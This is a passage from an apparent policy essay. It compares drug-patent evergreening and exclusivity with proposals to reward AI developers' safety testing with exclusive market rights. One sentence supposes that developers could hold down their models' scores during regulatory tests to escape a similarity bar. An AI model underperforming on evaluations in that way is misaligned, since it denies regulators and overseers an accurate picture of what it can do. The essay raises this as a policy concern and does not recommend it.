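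The firm reports its patents to the FDA, which lists them in a public register called the Orange Book. The agency does not check whether the patents are valid, or even whether they cover the drug. A generic maker that wants to enter before a listed patent expires has to argue that the patent is invalid or that its own version does not infringe it. If the branded firm promptly sues, the delay of up to 30 months applies even if the patent should never have been listed. The delay ends early if the generic maker wins.

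Suppose that the hypothetical drug whose patent now runs to July 2024 also has a patent on its coating that lasts until 2029. The coating patent nominally keeps generics out until then, but a generic maker could use a different coating or challenge the patent, and it would have a good chance of winning in court. In the cases that courts decided, branded firms won 92 percent of those over primary patents but only 32 percent of those over secondary patents, such as those on coatings.

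### Moving patients to a new version

A firm can also replace the drug before generics arrive, which critics call product hopping. It patents a slightly different version, such as a tablet instead of a capsule, then persuades doctors to prescribe it and may stop selling the old one.

This works because generics get most of their customers through substitution at the pharmacy. In nearly every state, a pharmacist may or must fill a prescription for a branded drug with an equivalent generic, so generic makers don't have to persuade doctors to prescribe their products. But a copy of the old capsule is not equivalent to the new tablet, so if most patients have already switched to the tablet, pharmacists have few prescriptions left to fill with the generic.

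The change to a drug can be trivial. Feldman (2023), in *Patent Term Extensions and the Last Man Standing*, describes a company that put its existing coated pill inside a capsule that had no effect. Other changes help some patients, for instance by letting them take fewer pills a day.

Repaying firms for testing with exclusivity can add to their incentive to switch patients to a new version of a drug. If approval of a new form or use depends on new clinical studies, US law gives the firm three years of data exclusivity for the change. Generic makers can still copy the old version, so the three years are worth most to a firm that has already moved its patients to the new one.

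### Dividing a disease into smaller groups

Congress created the seven years of exclusivity for rare-disease drugs, often called orphan drugs, to help firms that could not expect to recover their costs. In 1984 it changed the law so that a drug for a disease with fewer than 200,000 patients in the United States qualifies even if its maker expects a large profit.

A firm with a drug for a disease that affects 600,000 people therefore has a reason to define a group of 150,000 within it, perhaps by disease stage or a genetic marker. If the FDA accepts the group's condition as a rare disease and approves the drug for it, the firm gets seven years of exclusivity for that use. It can then try again with another group. FDA rules limit this by requiring the firm to explain why the drug would not suit the remaining patients.

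Feldman writes that companies have become adept at dividing patients in this way, and that seven of the ten highest-revenue drugs of 2015 had an orphan designation. That figure shows how far the programme has moved from unprofitable drugs, but it doesn't show how often firms split a disease to qualify, because a best-selling drug for a common disease may also treat a separate rare one. The exclusivity covers only the rare use, so a generic maker can often leave that use off its label and sell the drug for everything else. Splitting is therefore most profitable when the protected groups account for most of the sales.

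### Paying a competitor to wait

Suppose a branded drug earns $800 million a year without competition. If one generic enters, the branded firm earns $300 million and the generic maker $150 million. Keeping the generic out for a year is worth $500 million to the branded firm and costs the generic maker $150 million, so both firms gain if the branded firm pays the generic maker an amount between those two figures to stay out. Buyers lose because they keep paying the higher price.

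The payment is usually part of a settlement. The branded firm sues over a patent, and the two sides end the case by agreeing on a later date for the generic. Under the 1984 Act, other generic makers usually have to wait until the first challenger has used its 180 days as the only generic. Settling also lets the first challenger keep those 180 days, which it would risk losing if it continued the case.

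In 2013 the US Supreme Court accepted that an unexplained payment of this kind can be evidence of illegal collusion. Some payments are harder to recognise than cash. A branded firm may overpay a generic maker for services, or promise not to sell an unbranded version of its own drug during the 180 days.

### Nineteen years on paper and thirteen in practice

Feldman studied 236 drugs that had been on the market for at least ten years and on which Medicare and Medicaid had spent at least $10 million in 2019. The drugs had an average of 18.9 years of protection from approval to the expiry of the last patent or exclusivity. Three-quarters had some protection that outlasted the core patent, by an average of 7.2 years. Feldman concludes that companies have gamed the system to extend protection well beyond the 14 years Congress had in mind.

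This is nominal protection, which assumes that every patent holds until it expires. Studies that also look at when generics won approval or went on sale find a much shorter effective market life.

| Study | Drugs | Nominal protection | Effective market life |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feldman | 236 with high public spending in 2019 | 18.9 years | Not measured |
| Hemphill and Sampat | Drugs whose first generic won approval from 2000 to 2023 | 17.5 years | 13.0 years |
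| Morris and Kresh | 131 best-sellers of 2012 | 19.1 years | 13.4 years |

Morris and Kresh took their nominal figures from Feldman's database, so the choice of drugs explains little of the gap between 19 and 13 years. Generic makers often enter the market before a drug's last patent expires. Hemphill and Sampat found that 65 percent of secondary patents were still in force when the FDA approved the first generic, compared with 24 percent of primary patents.

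Durvasula and Ouellette found that the median number of patents per new drug rose from one for drugs approved in 1990 to seven for those approved in 2014, but effective market life stayed about the same.

Two of their examples show how both can be true. The FDA approved Singulair, an asthma drug, in 1998. Its one patent protected it for about 14 years, and the FDA approved a generic on the day the patent expired in 2012. Esbriet, a lung disease drug approved in 2014, eventually had 20 patents that would have protected it for nearly 19 years. But generic makers challenged the patents, and a generic went on sale after eight years, sooner than for Singulair.

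Later patents may still prolong exclusivity even though average effective market life has stayed stable. Generic makers challenged patents on about a fifth of the drugs approved in the mid-1980s and nearly 80 percent of those approved between 2005 and 2010. Without the extra patents, those challenges might have shortened effective market life. Durvasula and Ouellette call this an arms race, in which both sides spend more without gaining an advantage.

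Exclusivity also varied widely around the average. Of the 780 drugs they studied, 60 had more than 20 years without generic competition and 121 had less than seven. Their measure can also miss delays, because it stops when the FDA approves a generic. The FDA approved the first generic of Esbriet in 2019, but none reached the market until 2022, so the measure would record about five years instead of eight. It also ignores product hopping, since it treats a copy of any version of a drug as the end of exclusivity for every version. Morris and Kresh's figure avoids the first problem because it uses the dates when generics went on sale. Feldman's 19 years is therefore a poor guide to how long buyers usually wait, though it may be about right for drugs whose patents survive.

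### Whether later patents protect improvements

Drug firms and their defenders reply that later patents protect real improvements, which firms could not afford to make without that protection. If so, drugs with more patents should be better, improve more after launch or take longer to develop. Durvasula and Ouellette looked for these patterns in drugs approved between 1985 and 2014.

The number of patents on a drug showed no relationship to French regulators' ratings of how much it helps patients, though fewer than half of the drugs had a rating. Doctors prescribed drugs with more patents slightly more often in the first five years, but the difference could have been due to chance. Drugs that took longer to get from the first patent filing to approval did not have significantly more patents, so firms do not seem to use extra patents mainly to make up for slow testing.

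The best evidence for the industry is that each additional patent was associated with about 4 percent more clinical trials after approval. But the patents may not have caused the trials, since trials can produce findings that a firm then patents, and a drug that sells well attracts both. Drugs with more patents also received more FDA approvals for changes such as new dosage forms, as one would expect from product hopping, but not significantly more approvals for new diseases or groups of patients.

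Firms seem to put little value on many of these patents. They let nearly half of the patents in the Orange Book lapse early, although a large company would pay only $14,470 in fees to keep one in force for its full term.

None of this shows that any particular patent is worthless, and the measures of quality are crude. Morris and Kresh found no significant correlation between the number of patents on a drug and its effective market life, which they take as evidence that evergreening does not work. But this finding also undercuts the industry's defence, because if later patents do not keep generics out for longer, it is hard to see how they could pay for the improvements.

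### Who bears the cost

Feldman estimates that protection beyond the core patent cost at least $53.6 billion for 176 drugs. Feldman multiplied each drug's 2019 Medicare and Medicaid spending by its extra years of nominal protection, and assumed that generics would have been 31 percent cheaper. If generics had been 95 percent cheaper, the cost would have been $164.1 billion. Both figures may be too high, because Feldman assumed that no generic arrived until the last protection expired, and generics often arrive earlier. But the figures also leave out spending by private insurers and people who pay for their own drugs.

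Evidence from generics that did arrive early is more reliable. Hemphill and Sampat cite a study of drugs for high blood pressure sold between 2000 and 2008, which estimated that generic entry through patent challenges gained consumers $42 billion and cost producers $32.5 billion. Delaying generics therefore destroys value as well as moving money from buyers to firms, and in this case the lost value would have been $9.5 billion.

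Durvasula and Ouellette estimate that litigation over Orange Book patents costs $2 billion to $4 billion a year. They expect buyers to pay for some of it through higher prices, and some promising research projects to go unfunded because the expected return is lower.

The pattern is similar in other countries. In *What is the impact of intellectual property rules on access to medicines?*, Tenni, Moir and colleagues (2022) reviewed 91 studies and found that stronger drug monopolies generally went with higher prices, later availability and higher costs for patients and governments. Many of the studies were forecasts, and few covered poor countries. One study of past sales found that data exclusivity in Jordan had blocked generic competition for 79 percent of the medicines that 21 multinational firms launched there between 2001 and 2006.

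### Colchicine

Doctors have used colchicine, a plant-derived drug, to treat gout for centuries. Several American firms sold it as a cheap tablet without FDA approval because it predated the modern rules. In 2006 the agency began pressing the makers of such drugs to apply for approval, with evidence that the drugs were safe and effective.

URL Pharma ran a one-week trial of colchicine in 185 patients with gout attacks and studied how the drug interacts with other medicines. In 2009 the FDA approved the company's version of colchicine, Colcrys, and granted it three years of exclusivity for treating gout attacks and seven years for familial Mediterranean fever, a rare inherited disease that doctors were already treating with colchicine.

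Exclusivity would have been worth much less if the old colchicine tablets had stayed on sale. URL Pharma sued other makers, and in 2010 the FDA ordered the remaining unapproved versions off the market. The price rose from 9 cents a tablet to $4.85. Kesselheim and Solomon estimated in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 2010 that state Medicaid programmes had been spending about $1 million a year on the drug and might have to spend $50 million more.

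Testing colchicine showed that a low dose worked about as well as the traditional high dose and caused much less diarrhoea. The interaction studies helped doctors avoid dangerous combinations, including one with a common antibiotic. Colchicine is therefore a fair example of exclusivity paying for safety tests that nobody else had run. But the reward depended on how many people already took the drug, not on what the tests cost or how much doctors learned from them. A public grant could have paid for a one-week trial at a small fraction of what buyers spent.

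### Gilead's HIV drugs

Gilead, an American drug company, sold several HIV medicines containing TDF, an ingredient that can damage the kidneys and bones. It had also invented a related ingredient, TAF, that seemed likely to do less harm. Gilead stopped developing TAF more than 20 years ago but later resumed. In 2015 the FDA approved Genvoya, a combination pill that contains TAF.

About 24,000 patients who had taken TDF sued Gilead. Justia's *Gilead Tenofovir Cases* summarises their claim that Gilead held back TAF, a safer drug, to maximise its profits from TDF while patents still protected the older drug's sales. According to Fierce Pharma's *Drugmakers don't have 'duty to innovate', California court rules*, Gilead answered that its duty of care did not require it to develop a newer drug quickly, however safe that drug might be.

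A California appeals court let the negligence claims go ahead in January 2024, but the state's Supreme Court ruled for Gilead, six to one, on August 3, 2026. The patients had conceded that TDF was not defective and that Gilead had adequately disclosed its side effects, according to *Gilead Sciences Secures Landmark California Supreme Court* (2026) by Orrick, a law firm that favours the ruling. Groban wrote in the court's opinion, *Gilead Tenofovir Cases* (2026), that a wider duty could upend product liability law, since patients would no longer have to prove that anything was wrong with the drug they took. Gibson Dunn's *California Supreme Court Rejects a "Duty to Innovate" for Drug Manufacturers* points out that TAF had not completed large-scale trials or won approval when Gilead made its decision, and that the court's reasoning relied heavily on this.

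The ruling decided only what the law requires of a drug company, so the patients' account of why Gilead stopped work on TAF remains an allegation.

In a separate dispute, PrEP4All, a group that campaigns for access to HIV drugs, asked the patent office to refuse Gilead's patent extension for Genvoya and related drugs, alleging that Gilead had withheld important information from its application. The office rejected the petition in February 2020. The extension kept the drugs protected until 2025 instead of 2022. Morten, who represented PrEP4All, says this brought Gilead an estimated $10 billion in extra profit.

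If the patients' account is right, Gilead profited from the delay and then received extra protection for the drug it had delayed. The incentive to wait came from the patents on TDF, not from the extension. But the extension formula did little to discourage waiting, since it deducts time only for lack of diligence during testing and review.

### How much comes from repaying for testing

Most evergreening would continue if the law stopped repaying firms for testing, because secondary patents, product hopping and payments to competitors depend on ordinary patents and the rules for challenging them. In Feldman's sample, drugs without a patent term extension had 19.7 years of nominal protection, compared with 18.4 years for drugs with one. When other protection outlasted the core patent, the last protection to expire was a patent in 81 percent of cases and an exclusivity in the rest.

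Other forms of evergreening exist only because the law offers exclusivity as repayment. Firms can divide a disease into small groups to win orphan exclusivity, and URL Pharma gained control of colchicine without inventing anything new. The two kinds of evergreening can also reinforce each other. A secondary patent that survives a challenge delays the start of the six months of exclusivity earned for testing a drug in children, and may make those months more valuable.

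Patent term extensions probably delay generics more than most secondary patents do. Hemphill and Sampat found that 73 percent of extensions went to primary patents, which branded firms usually defend successfully. They also found that nominal protection was no shorter for drugs with long trials, because secondary patents made up the difference. But evergreening is an unreliable way to recover time lost to testing, because generic makers often defeated the secondary patents, leaving those drugs with a shorter effective market life.

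A law that gave AI developers a fixed period of exclusivity without relying on patents would avoid many of these disputes. It would still need to define which products qualify and when a changed version counts as new, and firms would have a strong incentive to stretch those definitions.

### One fixed period in place of patents

Durvasula and Ouellette propose a similar change for drugs. A firm could choose a single period, starting at approval, during which the FDA would approve no generic. In return, it would list its patents and give up the right to enforce them against generics after the period ends. The idea comes from the MODDERN Cures Act, a bill that offered 15 years and had 95 sponsors in 2013, split almost evenly between the parties. Lawyers who had represented branded and generic firms have since supported replacing the patent-based system.

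One advantage of starting exclusivity at approval is that the period could depend on what the trials showed, whereas firms file their first patent an average of 26 months before trials begin.

Durvasula and Ouellette use a simple model to choose the length. A drug costs *c* to develop and succeeds with probability *p*. If it succeeds, it earns a profit of *π* a year for the *t* years of exclusivity and nothing afterwards. The firm will develop it only if *p* × *t* × *π* is at least *c*. The drug is worth *v* a year to patients for *T* years, but high prices keep some of them from getting it during the exclusivity period, which reduces that value by a fraction *δ*. Society's expected gain is then:

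*p* × *v* × (*T* − *δt*) − *c*

The paper applies this to four hypothetical drugs. Each has a 10 percent chance of success and a useful life of 20 years, and exclusivity reduces its value to patients by 30 percent.

| Drug | Yearly value to patients | Development cost | Yearly profit | Exclusivity needed to break even |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | $8.5 billion | $300 million | $800 million | 3.75 years |
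| B | $3.6 billion | $600 million | $500 million | 12 years |
| C | $500 million | $200 million | $750 million | 2.67 years |
| D | $200 million | $400 million | $800 million | 5 years |

Drug D is worth developing for the firm but not for society. Even without exclusivity, its expected value to patients only just covers its cost, so any exclusivity makes it a net loss for society. A product hop could be such a drug, because it can earn a lot of money while barely helping anyone. Durvasula and Ouellette would exclude these drugs by requiring a minimum improvement over existing treatments.

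For the other three, five years of exclusivity would be enough for A and C but not B. Fifteen years would add B, worth $4.98 billion to society, but patients would lose $2.7 billion from ten more years of high prices for A and C, leaving a net gain of $2.28 billion. By the same formula, 12 years would do better still, yielding about $3.4 billion more than five years would. Durvasula and Ouellette suggest 12 years as a starting point for debate, partly because it matches the average protection that drugs get now.

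The model leaves out discounting, and this changes the result. Drug B's expected profit is $50 million a year. At a discount rate of 10 percent, that would be worth $500 million even if it continued forever, less than the $600 million cost of development. No period of exclusivity would then be long enough to recover that cost, and the case for 12 or 15 years over five would disappear. At 5 percent, B would need about 18 years.

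The plan would also be voluntary, because forcing firms to give up patents would break trade agreements and invite a constitutional challenge. Firms could therefore join when they expected their patents to give them less protection than the plan, and stay out when they expected more. Hemphill warned Congress in testimony on the earlier bill that 15 years would become "a floor, not a ceiling". Durvasula and Ouellette would put pressure on firms that stayed out by denying them other exclusivities and making Medicare favour drugs in the new system. Whether this worked would depend on how far Congress would go, since refusing to pay for a popular drug would anger the patients who need it.

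Regulators would also have to judge how much each drug improves on existing treatments, often before good evidence exists. One suggestion is to start with a short period of exclusivity and lengthen it if the firm later provides better evidence of the drug's benefits. That would give firms a reason to keep testing after approval, which patent term extension does not. But firms would still choose which trials to run, and would have a strong incentive to choose those most likely to make the drug look good.

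## What exclusivity could protect in an AI model, and for how long

Drug exclusivity keeps out copies, which would otherwise take most of a drug's sales, but lets different drugs compete. A frontier model usually loses customers to a better model from another developer or its own maker, and seldom to a copy. Ordinary drug exclusivity would not keep those better models off the market.

Most frontier models have no equivalent of a generic drug. The closest would be another company running the same weights, the learned numbers that determine how a model behaves. Developers of closed models sell access over the internet and keep the weights secret, which already prevents exact copying as long as the weights stay secret. Developers of open-weight models publish the weights for others to run. A legal ban on exact copies would add little for closed models and would defeat the purpose of open ones,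 so exclusivity for AI would have to cover something else.

### How quickly models lose their market

OpenAI released five main versions of its flagship model from GPT-5 in August 2025 to GPT-5.5 in April 2026, an average of 65 days apart by the dates that the research group Epoch AI lists. Anthropic's Claude Opus models came an average of 82 days apart over a similar period. The pace has held up since then. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) gives release dates for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 that are about 84 days apart.

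Models often come and go in 10 to 15 months, according to *An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe*, an article against approval rules in the newsletter Out of Control. One year is therefore a reasonable round figure for a model's market life, though a model can keep selling after its successor appears.

Open-weight models catch up well within that year. For each one, Raschka counted the days from when a proprietary model first reached the same score to when the open model's weights became public. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, was 64 days behind when its weights came out in November 2026. Amazon's Ergo, the leading American open-weight model, was 175 days behind in December. Epoch AI estimates that the lag has averaged four months since January 2026, and Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimates it at 4.4 months, based on the length of tasks models can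 complete.

These estimates may understate the lag. *How far behind are open models?* compared 17 benchmarks and found that open models trailed by four to six months on those with public questions and by eight to ten months on those with private ones. Developers can't train a model on questions they haven't seen, so the private benchmarks are probably the better guide.

Prices also fall quickly. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, estimate that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. The cost falls fastest when a level of performance is new, by 66 percent a quarter, and slows to 32 percent a quarter two years later. One possible reason they give is that companies can briefly charge a premium for a new level of performance before competition and better technology lower the price. *The Price of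 Progress* (2025) gives a lower estimate of 5- to 10-fold a year, which would still leave little time to charge a premium.

Profits may fall more slowly than prices, because models also become cheaper to run and lower prices attract more use. But Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* concludes that, because frontier models have only a small lead, a company would struggle to keep a market advantage with a fixed level of capability. It has to keep releasing better models or offer something else, such as better integration with other software.

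### What a 45-day delay would cost

Under the EU's code of practice for AI developers, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations. In the United States, President Trump's June 2026 order created a voluntary 30-day review window, according to Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026). Four weeks of tests followed by two and a half weeks of official review would take about 45 days.

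If a model would sell for one year and earn the same profit every day, a 45-day delay would cost its developer 12 percent of the year's profit. But rivals keep improving while the developer waits, so the lost days would probably have been the most profitable. If daily profit halves every six months from the date the model could have launched, the delay costs 21 percent of the year's profit.

Now suppose the law adds 45 days of protection at the end of the year, a compensation rate of one. The drug formula applies, with a factor for the change in profits:

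share of the loss repaid = *c* · e^(−*rG*) · (profit in the added time ÷ profit in the lost time)

With *c* = 1, a discount rate of 10 percent and *G* = 1 year, e^(−*rG*) is about 0.90. Profits halve twice during the year, so the last factor is one quarter, and the developer recovers about 23 percent of its loss. If the model would have earned $1 billion over the year, the developer loses about $210 million and recovers the equivalent of $47 million.

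The six-month halving is an illustration, not a measurement. The table shows how much the result depends on it.

| Profits over the year | Share of the year's profit lost to a 45-day delay | Share of that loss repaid by 45 extra days |
|---|---|---|
| Stay level | 12% | 90% |
| Halve | 16% | 45% |
| Halve every six months | 21% | 23% |
| Fall 13-fold, like prices | 29% | 7% |

For a drug with 12 years of protection, discounting removes most of the value of late repayment. For an AI model, discounting over one year removes only about a tenth, and the shortfall comes almost entirely from the model going out of date.

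Raising the compensation rate would help only up to a point. If profits halve every six months, the developer needs about 11 months of extra protection to make up for a 45-day delay. No amount of protection can make up for a delay of more than nine weeks, because the developer loses more at the start than the model could earn in all the time after its first year.

These figures apply only if one developer waits and its rivals don't. If every frontier developer had to test for the same 45 days, the rival model that takes a developer's customers would also arrive 45 days late. The developer would lose 45 days at the start and gain them at the end, even without exclusivity. At a discount rate of 10 percent, its model would be worth only about 1 percent less. Developers would have a stronger case for repayment if an agency reviewed some models much more slowly than others, or if their rivals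 did not have to test at all.

Some companies can still use a model while its public release is delayed. In April 2026 Anthropic held back its Mythos model from the public after in-house tests showed that it could find and exploit software vulnerabilities. Lyons (2026) notes in *White House AI Vetting Proposal Is Bad Policy* that Anthropic still gave a small group of companies, including Amazon and Google, access to the model so they could improve their defences. No law required the delay or compensated Anthropic for it.

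### Four possible designs

A law could reward safety testing with at least four kinds of protection, ranging from a right over one method to a right over a whole level of capability. All of these rewards are hypothetical.

| Design | What the developer could protect | Who would have to stay out | How officials or courts would enforce it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longer patents | A patented method | Anyone who uses the method | Lawsuits by the patent owner |
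| Data exclusivity | Its test results | Rivals that want to rely on those results | The regulator refuses to accept them |
| Ban on training on outputs | The model's answers | Developers that train on them | Usage records and checks on training data |
| Bar on similar models | A level of capability | Every other developer that reaches it | Comparison of scores before release |

### Longer patents

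AI patents generally cover a method, such as a way of training or running a model. Patent term extension does not cover AI models, so Congress would have to change the law to extend these patents.

A patent extension would come far too late. A patent filed on the day a model launched would last 20 years, about 19 years longer than the model. At a discount rate of 10 percent, 45 days added at the end would be worth about 14 percent of the 45 days lost at the start, provided the patented method had kept its full value. If the industry had switched to another method by then, the extension would be worth nothing.

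A patent would also be hard to enforce, because the owner has to show that a rival uses the method, and developers of closed models rarely reveal how their models work. In the few cases where an extension did matter, it could do harm if the patent covered a technique for making models safer, because other developers would have to wait longer to use it freely.

### Exclusive rights to test results

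Data exclusivity works for drugs because a generic maker needs to rely on the original drug's test results. AI developers have no general shortcut for relying on each other's tests, but the EU has created a limited one in the safety chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), a guide to complying with the AI Act drafted by Samwald, Bengio, Schaake and colleagues.

Under the code, a developer can compare a new model with an earlier one, called a safe reference model. If the new model counts as "similarly safe or safer" for a given risk, the developer can do without the independent outside evaluation that the code otherwise calls for. The reference model must have been on sale before the code came out, or have passed a full risk assessment and had its report sent to the EU's AI Office. The new model must then meet three conditions:

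- The developer foresees no materially different way in which it could cause the harm.
- It scores no higher than the reference model on relevant benchmarks, apart from small gains that don't materially raise the risk. The version in *AI Act Documents* specifies that these benchmarks must cover both general abilities and abilities linked to the risk.
- The developer knows of no difference between the models that would materially raise the risk.

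The code does not require the reference model to be the developer's own, but the developer must have "sufficient visibility" into its design, abilities and safeguards. The code presumes that a developer has this visibility into its own models and into any model for which it holds all the information needed for a full assessment, including the weights. A rival could not normally meet that standard for a closed model. With an open-weight model, it would have the weights but might still lack other necessary information, such as details of the training data.

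In practice, developers can use the shortcut mainly for their own models, so a ban on relying on a competitor's tests would prohibit something competitors can hardly do anyway. The shortcut also doesn't help a developer that wants to overtake the reference model, because a clearly more capable model doesn't meet the benchmark condition.

Test results also carry over less well between two AI models than between a drug and its generic, which share an active ingredient. Two models can get the same score and still behave differently when someone tries to misuse them. Data exclusivity would delay an AI competitor by weeks at most, because a rival that couldn't use the first developer's results could run its own evaluations in about a month, whereas a drug firm might need years of trials.

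Data exclusivity would matter more to companies that adapt someone else's open-weight model. They start from the same weights, so they can learn a good deal from the original tests. The original developer could charge them for using its results, which might help pay for testing models that others can download for free. But if the price were too high, many small companies would have to repeat the tests or avoid the model.

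The code encourages developers to share evaluation methods and does not require them to duplicate assessments that are still appropriate. If a reference model turns out not to be safe enough, the developer has six months to find another or complete the full assessment. Keeping test results secret would make it harder for outsiders to discover problems with a reference model.

### A ban on training on a model's outputs

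The closest AI comes to copying a drug is distillation, in which a developer sends a stronger model many questions and trains its own model on the answers. This can be much cheaper than working out how to produce equally good answers independently. Developers commonly forbid distillation in their terms of use, but a statutory right could also bind companies that never agreed to those terms, and courts could stop them from releasing the resulting model.

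Such a ban has an advantage over a wider right, because it leaves developers free to compete with models they trained independently. But it would be hard to enforce. The original developer may notice an account that sends an unusual number of questions, but it cannot see what the customer does with the answers. An official would have to inspect the suspected imitator's training data, which a foreign company could refuse to hand over. People also post AI answers online, so a developer might train on some of them unintentionally.

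A ban on distillation would be worth most in the first months, when few other models give answers as good. Open-weight models catch up after about four months on average, according to Epoch AI, and an imitator can often train on one of those instead. Adding 45 days to the end of a one-year ban would therefore give the developer almost nothing to compensate for a 45-day delay, though there may be good reasons to ban distillation from the first day.

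### A bar on models of similar capability

Of the four designs, only a bar on releasing similar models directly addresses the competition that ends a model's sales. A regulator would record the scores of the first model to pass its tests, then stop other developers from releasing a model with the same scores until the exclusivity period ended, even if they had trained and tested it independently. This goes further than market exclusivity for rare-disease drugs, which blocks only rival versions of the same drug.

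The regulator would first have to decide which models count as similar. On Epoch AI's capability index in April 2026, Claude Opus 4.7 scored 156.2, with an uncertainty range of 153.1 to 164.1, and GPT-5.5 scored 158.2, with a range of 155.4 to 165.8. The ranges overlap so much that the scores don't reliably show which model is more capable. If the regulator treated models with overlapping ranges as similar, exclusivity for whichever came out first would block the other.

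User ratings are just as close. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) gives scores from a site where people compare two models' answers and vote for the better one. In March 2026 Anthropic led with 1,503 points, followed by xAI with 1,495, Google with 1,494 and OpenAI with 1,481. By the usual formula for such ratings, a 22-point lead means that people prefer Anthropic's model to OpenAI's about 53 percent of the time. The report also notes that models reach top scores within months on benchmarks meant to last for years. A regulator would therefore have to keep changing its definition of similarity. Rivals could also try to hold down their scores during the tests.

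A general-purpose model has no single use that an exclusive right could cover. The AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024) argues that FDA-style review works best for particular applications, where reviewers can check safety and effectiveness for a stated purpose, and may be unworkable for the underlying models. Exclusivity also works best for particular applications, because lawmakers could define the market for a tool that reads chest X-rays much more easily than the market for a model that writes code, translates contracts and answers medical questions.

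Deciding whether exclusivity should also block better models is harder still. If it blocked only models of equal capability, a rival could avoid it by releasing a more powerful one. Developers would then have a reason to skip modest improvements and attempt larger jumps, which most need careful testing. If exclusivity blocked better models as well, public access to them would depend on the one developer that held it.

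### Blocking copies or blocking better models

Lawmakers would have to choose between a right that is worth little to the developer and one that seriously harms its customers. Longer patents, data exclusivity and a ban on distillation leave rivals free to release better models, so profits would keep falling as before. In the six-month illustration, the developer would recover at most 23 percent of its loss, and less if customers would have left for other reasons.

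A bar on similar and better models might keep profits level, in which case the repaid share would rise to 90 percent. The extra money would come from customers who would otherwise have bought something better or cheaper. At the early rate that Roodman and Bye report, the price of a new level of performance falls by about 41 percent in 45 days. If the bar froze that price, customers would be paying about 70 percent more after 45 days than they would without it. This is a high estimate, because even a protected developer could cut its price as the technology improved.

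The bar could also reduce safety. Suppose one developer's model passes its tests and wins the exclusive period. A month later, outsiders find that people can easily trick it into helping with cyberattacks. Another developer has an equally capable model that resists the same tricks, but the law keeps it off the market. Customers would have to use the less safe model or go without.

An exception for safer models could address this, much as the FDA can approve a rival version of a rare-disease drug if it is clinically superior, for example because it is safer. But the AI regulator would have to decide quickly which of two models was safer overall, when one might be better at refusing dangerous requests and the other less likely to deceive its users. Every rival would claim the exception. Accepting most claims would make the exclusivity worth little, while rejecting most would keep some safer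 models off the market.

Critics of approval rules already worry about the benefits people lose while they wait for a model. Out of Control compares delayed models with delayed heart drugs and warns that the losses could spread across the whole economy. A bar would add to these losses by also delaying models that had passed their own tests.

### Few leaders and many followers

A temporary monopoly does more damage in a market that already has few strong competitors. The newsletter Interconnects AI counted four substantive providers of closed models and many more developers of open-weight models. SemiAnalysis' *Are open models catching up* describes OpenAI and Anthropic as a duopoly, with open models threatening their profit margins.

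If four developers each released flagship models as often as OpenAI and Anthropic did in 2025 and early 2026, a new one would appear every 16 to 20 days. A 45-day bar would therefore delay two or three rival releases each time, and one developer's bar or another's could be in force for most of the year. Developers would have a strong reason to finish testing first, because one that finished a few days late would lose weeks of sales even if its tests had been more thorough.

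One argument for accepting this is that each bar would be short and the lead would keep changing hands, so no company would dominate for long. That might hold if the four stayed as close as they were in March 2026. But a developer shut out for 45 days would lose revenue and users that would have helped it build its next model, and the company that gained them would have a better chance of winning the next race.

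A 45-day bar would not delay open-weight models, since even Kimi K3.1 Pro arrived 64 days after the closed model it matched. To delay the typical open-weight competitor, the bar would have to last more than four months. Customers would then lose their main source of cheap alternatives. Mozilla found in September 2026 that the best open model was three points behind the leading closed model on a widely used index and cost 60 percent as much.

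A longer bar would also be hard to enforce. The government could order cloud companies not to offer a model during the exclusive period, but once a developer has published the weights, anyone can copy them. Mozilla reports that officials in Washington debated a ban on open weights in 2026 and decided against it. They would probably be no more willing to restrict open models to protect one company's sales.

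Foreign developers make the problem worse. By Raschka's measure, the best Chinese open-weight model was about three months ahead of the best American one in December 2026. An American law could stop the Chinese developer Moonshot from selling a model in the United States, just as drug law keeps out unapproved imports. It could not stop Moonshot from selling it elsewhere or publishing its weights online. American developers would have to obey the bar, so one with an equally good model might have to wait while a Chinese company won customers abroad.

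Supporters could argue that the United States is a large enough market to make the protection valuable even if it stops at the border. That is true for paid services sold to businesses, which have contracts and lawyers and would mostly obey the law. But the protection would then place the greatest burden on the customers and competitors most willing to follow the rules.

### Whether approval rules already favour large firms

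Lyons, writing for the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, argues that requiring approval before release favours established companies even without exclusivity. OpenAI and Anthropic can afford compliance more easily than a start-up can, so licensing leaves fewer competitors. Lyons adds that companies would have to standardise their products to meet the licence terms, leaving them fewer ways to compete. Out of Control makes a similar case about university labs and open-source developers, which may not survive a long delay.

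If large firms already gain from an approval rule, the case for compensating them is weaker. A developer that loses 45 days of sales but faces fewer competitors for years may gain more than it loses. Required testing gave branded drug firms a similar advantage over generic makers before 1984.

The AI Now Institute accepts that regulatory hurdles have reduced competition among drug firms, but argues that review before sale also produces information nobody would otherwise collect and can bring order to an unruly market. Much of what researchers know about how drugs work comes from investigations that firms had to carry out to win approval. If customers could rely on the results, testing might even help a little-known AI company with good results win business from a famous one. The company would need to be able to publish its results and sell its model, and a bar on similar models would stop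 it from selling.

Lawmakers can also limit the burden on small firms. Pending American bills put their heaviest duties on the largest developers, and the EU's code lets smaller companies comply in simpler ways. Those companies can also ask the AI Office for help with outside evaluations. These measures address part of Lyons's objection, though they help a mid-sized company less if it is just large enough to face the full duties.

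A small AI developer is less likely to benefit from exclusivity than a small drug firm. Small drug firms often depend on it because a protected drug gives them something to sell or license to a larger company. In AI, the right would go to the first company to reach a new level of capability, and frontier training takes more computing than most start-ups can afford.

Other companies' exclusivity would, however, affect start-ups. A firm too small to face the testing duty could finish a cheap and capable model but be blocked because a larger developer had reached the same scores a few weeks earlier. Lawmakers could exempt small firms from this restriction as well, but customers could then switch to their models, leaving the larger developer with little exclusivity.

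## Whether exclusivity would buy thorough testing of AI models

If lawmakers accepted the cost to customers and offered exclusivity for safety testing, the regulator would have to measure how well each developer had tested its model, whereas a regulator that only punishes can wait until something goes wrong. Developers would adjust to whatever the regulator measured.

### What the regulator would have to see

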